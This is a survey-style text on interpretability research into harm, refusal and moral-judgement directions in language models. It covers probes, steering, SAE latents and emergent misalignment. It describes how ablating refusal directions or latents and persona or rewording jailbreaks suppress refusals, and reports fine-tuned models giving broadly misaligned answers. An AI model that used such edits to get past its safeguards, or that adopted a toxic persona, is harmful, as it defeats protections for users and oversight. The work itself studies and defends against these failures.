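Some studies leave whole datasets out of training instead. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) trained detectors on six safety benchmarks and tested them on a seventh, in nine models. A linear probe and a difference-in-means method, both using several layers, each had an AUROC of 0.889 on the benchmark left out. On benchmarks included in training, the difference-in-means method had scored 0.043 lower than the probe. Simple averages thus seem to lose less performance on new data than fitted boundaries do, which tentatively supports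 the idea of a general harm direction. But, as in the DeepMind experiment, the new data may not have involved new kinds of harm.

Detecting harm is harder when harmful and harmless requests are matched. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five detectors had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad set of harmful and harmless requests. On 70 matched pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, their AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At its original threshold, each detector classified only 1 to 22 of the 70 harmless requests as harmless. Much of what the detectors had learned to recognize was apparently shared by both requests in a pair, such as the topic.

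A test on weights comes closer to leaving out a category of harm. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights most important for producing one kind of harmful response, excluding examples that overlapped with the kind they would test. Setting those weights to zero greatly reduced harmful responses of other kinds while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The important weights for different kinds of harm overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

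If the model handled each kind of harm separately, we would expect much less transfer. Safety training may partly explain the shared weights, because harmful responses were much easier to remove selectively in models that had received it. The result also concerns how models produce harmful answers. They may use different mechanisms to recognise harmful requests, since they could still identify such requests and explain why they were dangerous after losing the shared weights.

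## What refusal and moral judgement depend on: intervention experiments

Showing which general directions a model uses requires interventions, because neither a probe's accuracy nor the angles between directions can show this. Most of these interventions concern refusal, which is easy to observe.

### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. According to the summary in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), a model refuses fewer harmful requests when its activations lack this direction, and refuses even harmless requests when the direction is strong.

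The refusal direction was the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so this direction, like the general harm direction, combines harm with refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by their effects instead. They used gradient descent to find directions that control refusal while leaving replies to harmless requests mostly alone. The search turned up several directions, and also whole cones of them. With $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another, a cone is the set of all combinations

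$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from zero, and every direction in it affects refusal. The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal.

The existence of a cone doesn't show that the model normally uses every direction in it, since a large push can work even along a direction the model barely uses. The search also showed that the difference in means contains something besides refusal. Removing the difference in means from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score on a truthfulness test from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4.

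Wollschläger and colleagues also point out that two directions at right angles need not be independent. Suppose that harm has the direction $h$ in an early layer, that refusal has the direction $r$, and that $h \cdot r = 0$. A later layer could then compute

$$x \;\to\; x + (h \cdot x)\, r .$$

Adding the harm direction $h$ to a harmless request makes this model refuse, although $h$ has no component along the refusal direction $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore count two directions as independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected, including in later layers. They still found more than one refusal direction by this stricter standard. A cosine near zero between the harm and refusal directions shows that they differ, but the harm direction may still cause the model to refuse.

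Joad and colleagues compared refusals made for different reasons. They collected eleven sets of requests, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests that lack necessary information, requests that treat the model as if it had a body, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For each set, they computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between 32 of its requests and 32 ordinary ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions for unsafe requests were more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

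But steering with any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. On a test set of 200 requests, stronger steering increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

A shared component would explain why different directions act as one control. If every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, we can write each as

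$$r_i = \sqrt{0.5}\,p + \sqrt{0.5}\,c_i ,$$

with $p$ common to all of them. A push of one unit along any $r_i$ then moves the activation 0.71 units along $p$. Removing one direction does less, because it takes away only a quarter of the squared length of each of the others. This fits another of their results. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for unsafe requests, the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were vague, impossible or treated it as human.

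The cosines may exaggerate how much the directions share, because ten of the eleven sets used the same pool of ordinary requests. Subtracting the same average from each set creates a common component, as in the example with recipes and homework. The steering results are better evidence, since there is no obvious reason why a component that only reflected the ordinary requests would produce refusals.

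Joad and colleagues then used SAEs to look for the shared part. For each set, they ranked latents by how much more often each one fired on refused requests than on ordinary answered ones, and kept the top ten. Many latents recurred across sets, forming what the researchers call a refusal core, while others were specific to a topic or style of refusal. Steering with the average decoder direction of a set's latents produced the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals.

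Here an SAE has general latents that fire alongside specific ones, so absorption hasn't removed every general latent related to safety. But the division into core and specific latents may depend on the size of the dictionary. And a latent that fires both on hate speech and on a question too vague to answer can't represent harm.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harm from refusal by studying cases where a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When a model answers a harmful request, its activation should resemble those for other harmful requests if it reflects harm, and those for harmless requests that the model also answered if it reflects refusal.

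Activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, clustered by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harm direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, according to their slides.

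Clustering alone can't show what the later token represents. Zhao and colleagues note that a model might answer a harmful request because it misjudged the request as harmless. The activations at the later token would then cluster by the model's mistaken judgement of harm, which would look like clustering by refusal. Steering with the two directions doesn't immediately resolve this either, because both directions made the models refuse harmless requests.

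They solved this with what they call the reply-inversion task, in which a model that recognises harm should give a positive reply instead of its usual negative one. The prompt describes what a user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The table shows the typical replies, using Zhao and colleagues' examples of a cake and a bomb.

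| Change to the activations | Ordinary harmless request | Could making a cake cause harm? | Could making a bomb cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answers it | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Add the harm direction | Refuses | "Certainly" | |
| Subtract the harm direction | | | "No" |
| Add the refusal direction | Refuses | "No" | "No" |

The harm direction changes the model's judgement in both cases. The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since the model would have said "No" anyway. The bomb example is better evidence, because adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If that direction represented harm, adding it should have left the answer at "Certainly" or made that answer more likely.

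However, a model that wrongly answers "No" has still answered the question rather than declined to answer it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mostly represents surface features of refusal, such as negative words. The experiment shows that this direction can change what the model says without changing its judgement in the way the harm direction does. It doesn't show that the model has a general concept of declining to help.

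The effect of the harm direction also differs between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the task with new directions. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5 14B and, at first, 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter test on Llama that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length, it reversed no replies and pushed the answers slightly towards "safe". The original experiments used Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Llorente-Saguer describes their scope as three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

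Jailbreaks provide separate evidence for the distinction. Zhao and colleagues found that on some jailbreak prompts the refusal signal was weak while the harm signal remained strong. They built a detector that checks whether a request's activation is closer to the harmful cluster or the harmless one. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, the detector was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

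The angle between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) measured it throughout Llama 3.1 8B and found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers. The same general structure appeared in five model families.

Zhao and colleagues made a model refuse harmless requests by adding the harm direction, but *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even a very large increase in harm recognition caused no additional refusals. This apparent contradiction may arise because the negative result holds when the attention heads that carry the refusal signal aren't active. In the toy model above, this amounts to removing the later layer that turns $h$ into $r$. The harm direction would still change how the model interprets a request, but it could not cause a refusal.

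Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that whether a model expresses a refusal also depends on a late-layer direction for the persona it adopts, and that this direction can block the refusal.

### A harm direction shared between languages

A multilingual model can recognise harm in much the same way across several languages but refuse much less often in some of them. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indic languages. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, translated into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

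They computed a harm direction for each language from the request's activations. In layer 11 of 19, the English direction had an average cosine of 0.90 with the Indic directions, which averaged 0.95 with one another. So the model has something close to one harm direction for all six languages. These pairs rule out a direction that only represents alarming English words, but they don't test whether different kinds of harm share a direction.

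Kompella and Mahajan then compared activations when the model refused with activations when it complied. The difference was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. It was small in the early layers and very large in the last ones, where the model produces its output words.

Unlike the results above, another experiment by Kompella and Mahajan suggests that harm detection does affect refusal. They added the harm direction in layer 10. Adding it for a single forward pass (the computation that produces one token) made a refusal more likely according to that layer's activations, but the effect had vanished by the output. When they added it for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval 50 to 78%), but only 4% of the harmless requests. A random direction of the same length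 produced refusals in about 13% of cases.

So the harm direction can cause refusals in this model even though it is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, which is the situation Wollschläger and colleagues warned about. It acts through the text the model generates, including its written reasoning, and through later layers that turn it into a different direction. In a smaller comparison, adding the harm direction produced refusals in 93% of cases at layer 8 but only 29% at layer 14, where the outcome was apparently almost settled. The direction computed from refusals themselves caused refusals in at most one of five attempts.

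Kompella and Mahajan may go too far in concluding that the lower refusal rate in Indic languages isn't a failure to detect harm. The harm direction had a length of 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages, so harmful and harmless requests were further apart in English. If later layers need a strong enough signal before the model refuses, the weaker signal could explain part of the difference in refusal rates, and adding more of the harm direction should restore refusals. The result about generated text also comes from only one model. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also wrote its refusals in late layers, but it doesn't produce written reasoning, so they couldn't test the generated-text result on it.

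In languages that a model knows poorly, the harm signal itself may be missing. *Minionese* (2026) sorted languages into four tiers and examined Qwen, Aya and Llama models. In English, the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the main refusal direction was 9.7 for Qwen, 6.1 for Aya and 2.8 for Llama, but in the lowest tier it was close to zero for all three. The study attributes this to a collapsed representation of harm, since the direction works in other languages. If a harm latent did not activate in one of these lowest-tier languages, the weakness could be in the model and not in the SAE, as with the B latent that missed Indonesian verbs.

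### Moral judgement and refusal in OLMo-3

Besides harm, a general concept of wrongness could guide a refusal. The two differ because people judge some harmless actions to be wrong and some harmful ones to be justified. Reblitz-Richardson studied whether refusal draws on the same information as moral judgement. Most of the work used OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released many intermediate versions from its training.

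To locate moral content, the study first took the difference in means between moral and neutral text in each of three datasets: short stories about everyday choices, fables, and plain statements about right and wrong. One pair contrasts a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist with a driver who slows down for a cyclist and waits at a traffic light. The three directions were distinct, and together they span what the study calls the moral subspace.

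Three directions always span a subspace, so this alone doesn't establish a general moral concept. Better evidence is that classifiers trained on one dataset detected moral content in the others almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1. This resembles the test of training on nine kinds of harm and testing on the tenth. The datasets therefore share a moral component, or at least something that distinguishes moral from neutral text in all three, but it may be small.

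Earlier work by Reblitz-Richardson suggests how large it might be. Directions for different moral foundations, a set of basic concerns proposed by psychologists, had an average cosine of 0.23 to 0.27. If we assume six equally long directions with a cosine of 0.25, the formula from the ten-category example puts the largest common direction's share at

$$0.25 + \frac{0.75}{6} = 0.375 .$$

The measured share was 0.379, compared with 0.179 for random directions. On these figures, different moral concerns overlap, but about three quarters of each direction's squared length is specific to that concern.

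The moral subspace formed early. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the moral direction already had a cosine of 0.869 with its fully trained version, and this had reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Instruction fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later training hardly moved it. The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, about twice what random directions with similar statistics would give. Most of the refusal direction therefore seems to come from the training that turned OLMo-3 into a chat model.

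To test what refusal and judgement each depend on, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of similar requests that should receive opposite moral judgements. For example, one request asks for help embezzling from an employer and the other asks for help keeping the employer's accounts honestly. The experiment copied activations from one request to the other at the point where the model is about to reply, and measured how far this moved the model towards refusal and towards a different moral judgement. It then repeated the copying with only the top $k$ moral directions:

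$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of copying only the top } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of copying everything}} .$$

This experiment used up to 16 moral directions, not just the three above. If refusal and judgement depend on the same moral information, $R(k)$ should rise for both as $k$ grows.

| Moral directions copied | Moral judgement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
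| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped increasing after three. Copying random directions had almost no effect on either. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and does not depend on most of the moral content that the model uses for judgement.

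The 0.33 figure also means the harm direction leaves about two thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained. Refusal may depend on other differences between the paired requests, such as their topics or specific kinds of harm. The evidence that refusal doesn't depend on most moral content is therefore stronger than the evidence that it depends mainly on harm.

The sample is also small, with 42 pairs from an original set of 23 and a second set of 19, though the pattern appeared in both sets. At 16 directions, the 95% interval for refusal runs from 0.13 to 0.41, well below the estimate of 0.66 for judgement. But the study gives no interval for the gap between refusal and judgement at each value of $k$, and the interval for a related difference between them, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero.

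OLMo-3 is an awkward model for this question because it rarely refuses. In one test, it refused only about 17% of even the most harmful requests. The experiment therefore measured movement along the refusal direction, and this movement might not have changed the reply. Replicating the result in a model that refuses most harmful requests would be useful.

### Other models draw the line elsewhere

Llama 3.1 8B refuses much more often, and its refusals seem to depend on moral content more broadly. Reblitz-Richardson ran the copying experiment on it and on Qwen2.5 7B, with these results:

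| Model | Refusal, from moral directions | Refusal, from the harm direction alone | Judgement, from moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.38 | About 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

In Llama, the moral directions reproduce as much of the effect on refusal as on judgement. In Qwen, refusal depends on more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether it depends on less than judgement does. In a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal direction was more similar to the harm direction than to the rest of the moral subspace, but Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the copying experiment on this model.

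Removing the refusal direction barely changed moral judgement accuracy in OLMo-3, which was 0.73 instead of 0.75. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. Refusal and moral judgement are therefore connected in this way in Llama, but don't seem to be in OLMo-3.

The interventions point to different conclusions in the two models, and they are more informative than the angles, which don't show this difference. At the token where the model's reply is determined, the cosine between refusal and moral judgement was 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson interprets these low values as active separation, but 0.10 is unremarkable in OLMo-3. The activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and two random directions in 15 dimensions have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10 about three times in ten.

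These comparisons are tentative. Reblitz-Richardson tested Llama at layer 12 to match the depth used in OLMo-3, and acknowledges that this choice could affect the result. The models also differ in their training data and developers, so we can't tell why Llama's refusals draw on more moral content. Reblitz-Richardson treats OLMo-3 as the only full causal test and the other models as checks.

The moral directions come from stories and statements, while the harm direction comes from requests to a chatbot. In GPT-OSS, only 18% of the harm direction lay inside the moral subspace. The two concepts may be that different, but the low overlap could also come partly from the study taking its activations from different kinds of text and different tokens.

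### Which general concept is the latent missing?

A model can have general concepts of harm, refusal and moral judgement that are distinct from one another. It can refuse a question because it lacks information, represent a request as harmful but still answer it, or judge a character in a story when there is no request to refuse. A latent for any of the three could fire on most harmful requests, and researchers could then label it "harm".

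Any test for absorption in this area should therefore take the model's reply into account. If the model writes the fake invoice, a refusal latent should be inactive, even if the model represents the request as harmful. If the model refuses and the latent is still inactive, that is harder to explain without an error in the SAE or a separate route to refusal that the latent doesn't cover.

The token at which a latent is read also matters. Joad and colleagues used only existing SAEs and read them just before the model's reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by refusal. They left the end of the user's request, where activations cluster by harm, to future work. A latent from their refusal core could be inactive at that earlier token simply because the model hasn't yet computed whether to refuse.

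The reply-inversion task could help name such a latent. A researcher could add the latent's decoder direction to the activations for the cake question. If the answer changes to "Certainly", the latent affects the model's judgement of harm. If the answer stays at "No" but adding the same direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request for a cake recipe, "refusal" is a better name. Testing for a moral judgement latent would require a different question, about an action that is wrong but causes no obvious harm, such as secretly breaking a promise to someone who has died.

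## Editing a value through a sparse latent or a dense direction

Suppose an editor wants a chat model to give more weight to harm of every kind. The editor needs a representation that covers all the cases, including the fake invoice, and that can be changed without changing much else. The model's behaviour must depend on this representation. It must also reflect what the model pursues or avoids, not only the model's information about human norms. A crime novelist knows which acts readers will condemn and uses that knowledge to write about them. Similarly, a language model could predict which requests people would call harmful without being any less likely to help with them.

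An accurate harm probe doesn't establish any of the four conditions. It can miss a whole category of harm or read information that later layers ignore, and its accuracy doesn't show what else lies along its direction. Because people supplied the labels, a probe that predicts them shows at most that the model represents how people sort requests. Interventions are better evidence that behaviour depends on a direction, but they don't establish the other conditions.

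### Three absorbed categories

In the shared case of ten kinds of harm, category $i$ has the activation $p + c_i$. Suppose an SAE has a parent latent with the decoder direction $p$ that fires on seven of the categories. It doesn't fire on the other three, including fraud, because the SAE has merged $p$ into each category's own latent. Suppose also that the activation for a toxicologist's harmless question about poison contains 0.4 units of $p$, and that the parent latent fires only above 0.5. The table shows how much of $p$ each activation contains after each edit.

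| Edit | Seven ordinary categories | Three absorbed categories | Toxicologist's question | Unrelated harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Set the parent latent to zero | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Remove the component along $p$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double the parent latent | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Double the component along $p$ | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Clamp the parent latent to 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |

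Setting the parent latent to zero removes the shared component from seven categories and leaves three, including fraud, untouched. If the model refuses whenever there is more than 0.5 of $p$, it will now help with seven kinds of harm and still refuse fraud. Doubling the latent doubles the shared component in the same seven categories and leaves fraud unchanged.

Removing or doubling the component along $p$ affects all ten categories, but it also changes everything else that lies along $p$. Doubling it raises the toxicologist's harmless question from 0.4 to 0.8, so the model refuses to answer. Clamping, which fixes the latent at one value on every token, makes the model refuse everything. It also overshoots on the absorbed categories because they already contained a unit of $p$ that the parent latent's activation didn't reflect.

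All of these edits use the same direction, but they differ in whether the change depends on the latent's activation. An editor with an absorbed latent can therefore get the dense edit without a better SAE by applying the latent's decoder direction to every activation. Doing so bypasses the latent's encoder, which left fraud unedited but also protected the toxicologist's question from the edit.

In practice the editor doesn't know $p$ and would probably use the pooled direction $w = p + \bar{c}$. Deleting $w$ still removes all of $p$ and turns category $i$ into $c_i - \bar{c}$. But a real pooled direction also contains whatever else distinguishes the harmful requests from the harmless ones. This may be why deleting the difference in means reduced Gemma 2 2B's truthfulness more than deleting a direction optimised for refusal did.

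In the separate case there is no $p$, and deleting the pooled direction removes only a tenth of each category's squared length, so the editor would have to remove ten directions. Shah and colleagues deleted all 55 of their subcategory directions. This hardly changed the model's safety, but its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Deleting only the dominant direction raised accuracy to 0.60. Since those directions probably had little to do with harm, the experiment mainly shows that an edit can have side effects without the intended effect.

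### The cost of clamping a refusal latent

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried the clamping edit on Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which latents fired during its refusal. Fewer than 100 latents fired on at least two tokens. They clamped these candidates to 12 on a sample of 250 other prompts and chose the latent that raised refusals of unsafe prompts most consistently.

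The table compares two settings of that latent against a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes jailbreaks. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| | No steering | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
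| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The latent clearly affects refusal, and the effect extends well beyond Molotov cocktails. But it fails the condition that little else should change. At the stronger setting, the model refused two thirds of safe prompts, and its MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the MMLU questions, so the score fell because the model gave more wrong answers, choosing option C far too often.

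A control experiment suggests that accuracy falls because of the clamping itself, although safety and ability could still be entangled inside the model. Clamping a latent for Western philosophy could lower accuracy even more than clamping the refusal latent. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal latent produced a similar trade-off, raising refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowering MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%.

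Absorption can't explain these side effects, because clamping adds the latent's direction whether or not the latent would have fired, including in absorbed cases. Adding a dense direction to every token could do similar damage, but the study didn't test this. Constant steering can be more selective, though. The harm direction that Kompella and Mahajan added in Sarvam-30B caused far more refusals of harmful requests than of harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a prompt, which would leave most safe prompts unaffected.

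### Steering towards a topic

In AxBench, which covered many more concepts, the difference in means steered better than SAE latents, and the linear probe did worse than both. The steering score is the harmonic mean of ratings for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, so one low rating lowers it sharply. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

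A single direction can do much better if it is trained for both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 learns one direction that must detect the concept and also make the model more likely to write text containing it. It detected concepts about as well as the probe, with an average AUROC of 0.938, and its steering score was 0.543, more than twice that of the difference in means. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights, scored 0.615 on steering. The probe's poor steering therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks a direction that can control the concept, because the probe's training never rewarded finding one.

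The comparison also favored SAEs in one respect, because Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from the names of existing latents. Every concept therefore had a latent that supposedly represented it, whereas someone trying to edit how a model represents harm can't assume that such a latent exists. But some of the names were poor, and many described particular words more than general ideas.

*Steering LLMs?* gave latents in Gemma 2 9B better names by matching them to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each site it kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several sites the latents then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting scores rose too, so part of the latents' gain came from simpler concepts. Prompting still steered better than the latents, but the gap mostly closed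 when the judge rated only whether the concept appeared.

Absorbed latents could do well in this procedure. Its matching score treats each concept as rare, so it penalises false alarms much more than misses, and absorption mainly causes misses. Latents from sparser and denser SAEs also steered about equally well, although sparser SAEs usually have more absorption. Both points fit the toy model, in which absorption damages the encoder but leaves the decoder direction intact. However, the procedure kept only the best matches, so it doesn't show that an SAE has a good latent for every concept an editor might choose.

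Steering can also succeed on AxBench without changing a value. Steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge succeeds if the model brings up the bridge. A model steered towards harm in the same way would bring up harm more often, which could mean more warnings, refusals or violent stories. To test for a change in values, a researcher would have to measure the model's choices when avoiding harm conflicts with something else, such as finishing a task.

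### Narrow training and broad misconduct

The best evidence for a broad disposition that affects a model's choices comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training GPT-4o on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. If a model had entirely separate dispositions for each kind of misconduct, training on code should have changed little besides its code.

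Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on the same prompts and ranked latents by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while the answers stayed coherent.
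3. They subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models, which reduced the misalignment.

The strongest latent normally fires on speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Its activation separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. A sparse latent can therefore meet the condition that broad behaviour depends on it, even if it may fail to fire in some cases where it should. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

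But the disposition has more than one part. Wang and colleagues found that the ten latents produced different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. The ten latents' decoder directions were more similar to each other than those of random latents, but not identical. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight misaligned behaviours in models trained on different datasets. In its pooled analysis, one component accounted for 77.5% of the variation, though some of this could simply reflect that certain datasets make a model worse at everything.

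### Do separate runs find the same direction?

If models trained on different kinds of misconduct change along the same direction, that direction would be a good target for editing. Nadaf compared three published versions of Qwen2.5 14B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. Their activations shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes.

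Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used the same three kinds of advice on a 3B model from the same family and looked for the attention heads, which move information between tokens, responsible for the misaligned answers. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three versions. Restoring the top five heads' original outputs reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance version, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports version, and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version. Each result comes from only nine prompts, but changing random heads in the same layers had much less effect.

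All three datasets consist of people asking for advice, which may explain much of the agreement. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions from datasets in different formats. In a 32B OLMo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. In a Qwen model, the direction from medical advice rewritten as code had a cosine of 0.46 with the direction from the original advice.

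In the OLMo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. Removing a "misalignment direction" found in one version of a model can therefore make another version worse.

Other evidence also suggests that the training data matters. Li and colleagues could predict how malicious a fine-tuned model's answer would be from the distance between the prompt and the training data in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the rapid recovery of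 misaligned models in its experiments came largely from differences in response length between the datasets. These findings suggest a disposition that spreads widely but unevenly, and whose direction depends partly on how the model acquired it.

### Removing the disposition

Nadaf's experiments come closest to fully testing a dense edit to a disposition. To find the subspace, Nadaf gave the original Qwen model the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Since the answers were worded identically, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Subspaces from four domains, including code, overlapped far more than expected by chance.

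Adding this subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The model's behaviour therefore depends on something that the domains share and that existed before the bad training.

The same edit worked much less well on a finished model. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model during text generation eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit the subspace out of the weights also failed. After one of them, a push of the original size still brought the misalignment back, and about 97% of the relevant direction lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

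The successful edit during training wasn't selective either. The model no longer learned the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, such as giving bad medical advice, and adherence fell from 0.902 to zero. The drop doesn't show whether the edit removed a tendency to act recklessly or the ability to represent a reckless character at all. Someone editing the model would probably want to keep that ability, since the model needs it to write fiction or recognise a swindler. The adherence score also depends partly on the same alignment rating as the main result, so it isn't independent evidence of a loss.

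This evidence gives some indirect support for a unified value concept. It makes it unlikely that a model's behavior comes only from unrelated rules for code, medicine and finance. But the shared part seems to concern the character the model adopts, and a reckless character differs from a careful one in more than its attitude to harm. The experiments also don't show that this direction matches the general harm direction from users' requests. The fake invoice could lack a general harm component even if a model with a villainous persona would readily write it.

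### Tying harm recognition to refusal

An editor can also leave the model's concept of harm unchanged and alter how the model acts on it. *HARC* does this for refusal, because models can represent harm without refusing. In Llama 3.1 8B, a jailbreak that assigned the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harm signal in place, while one that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal. In both cases, the harm signal was strong once the model was writing its harmful answer.

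The method fine-tunes the model with LoRA. For a harmful request, it takes the activation $h_1$ at the end of the request and $h_2$ at the end of the whole prompt, and adds this term to the loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; m - \cos(h_1, v_{\text{harm}})\big) + \max\big(0,\; m - \cos(h_2, v_{\text{refusal}})\big).$$

The term reaches zero when both activations align with their directions by at least the margin $m$. For harmless requests, a similar term penalises any positive alignment. The same terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, using directions fitted on those tokens. Two more terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. The method recomputes the directions every 200 steps because training gradually moves them.

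The edit reduced the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5 7B. Average scores on general ability hardly changed. Llama's refusals of safe prompts fell from 10.9% to 3.5% on one test and stayed about the same on another. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests reduced the jailbreak success rate to 15.7%, but the model then refused 23.9% of the safe prompts on the first test. The edit is much more selective than clamping a refusal latent, although it requires training.

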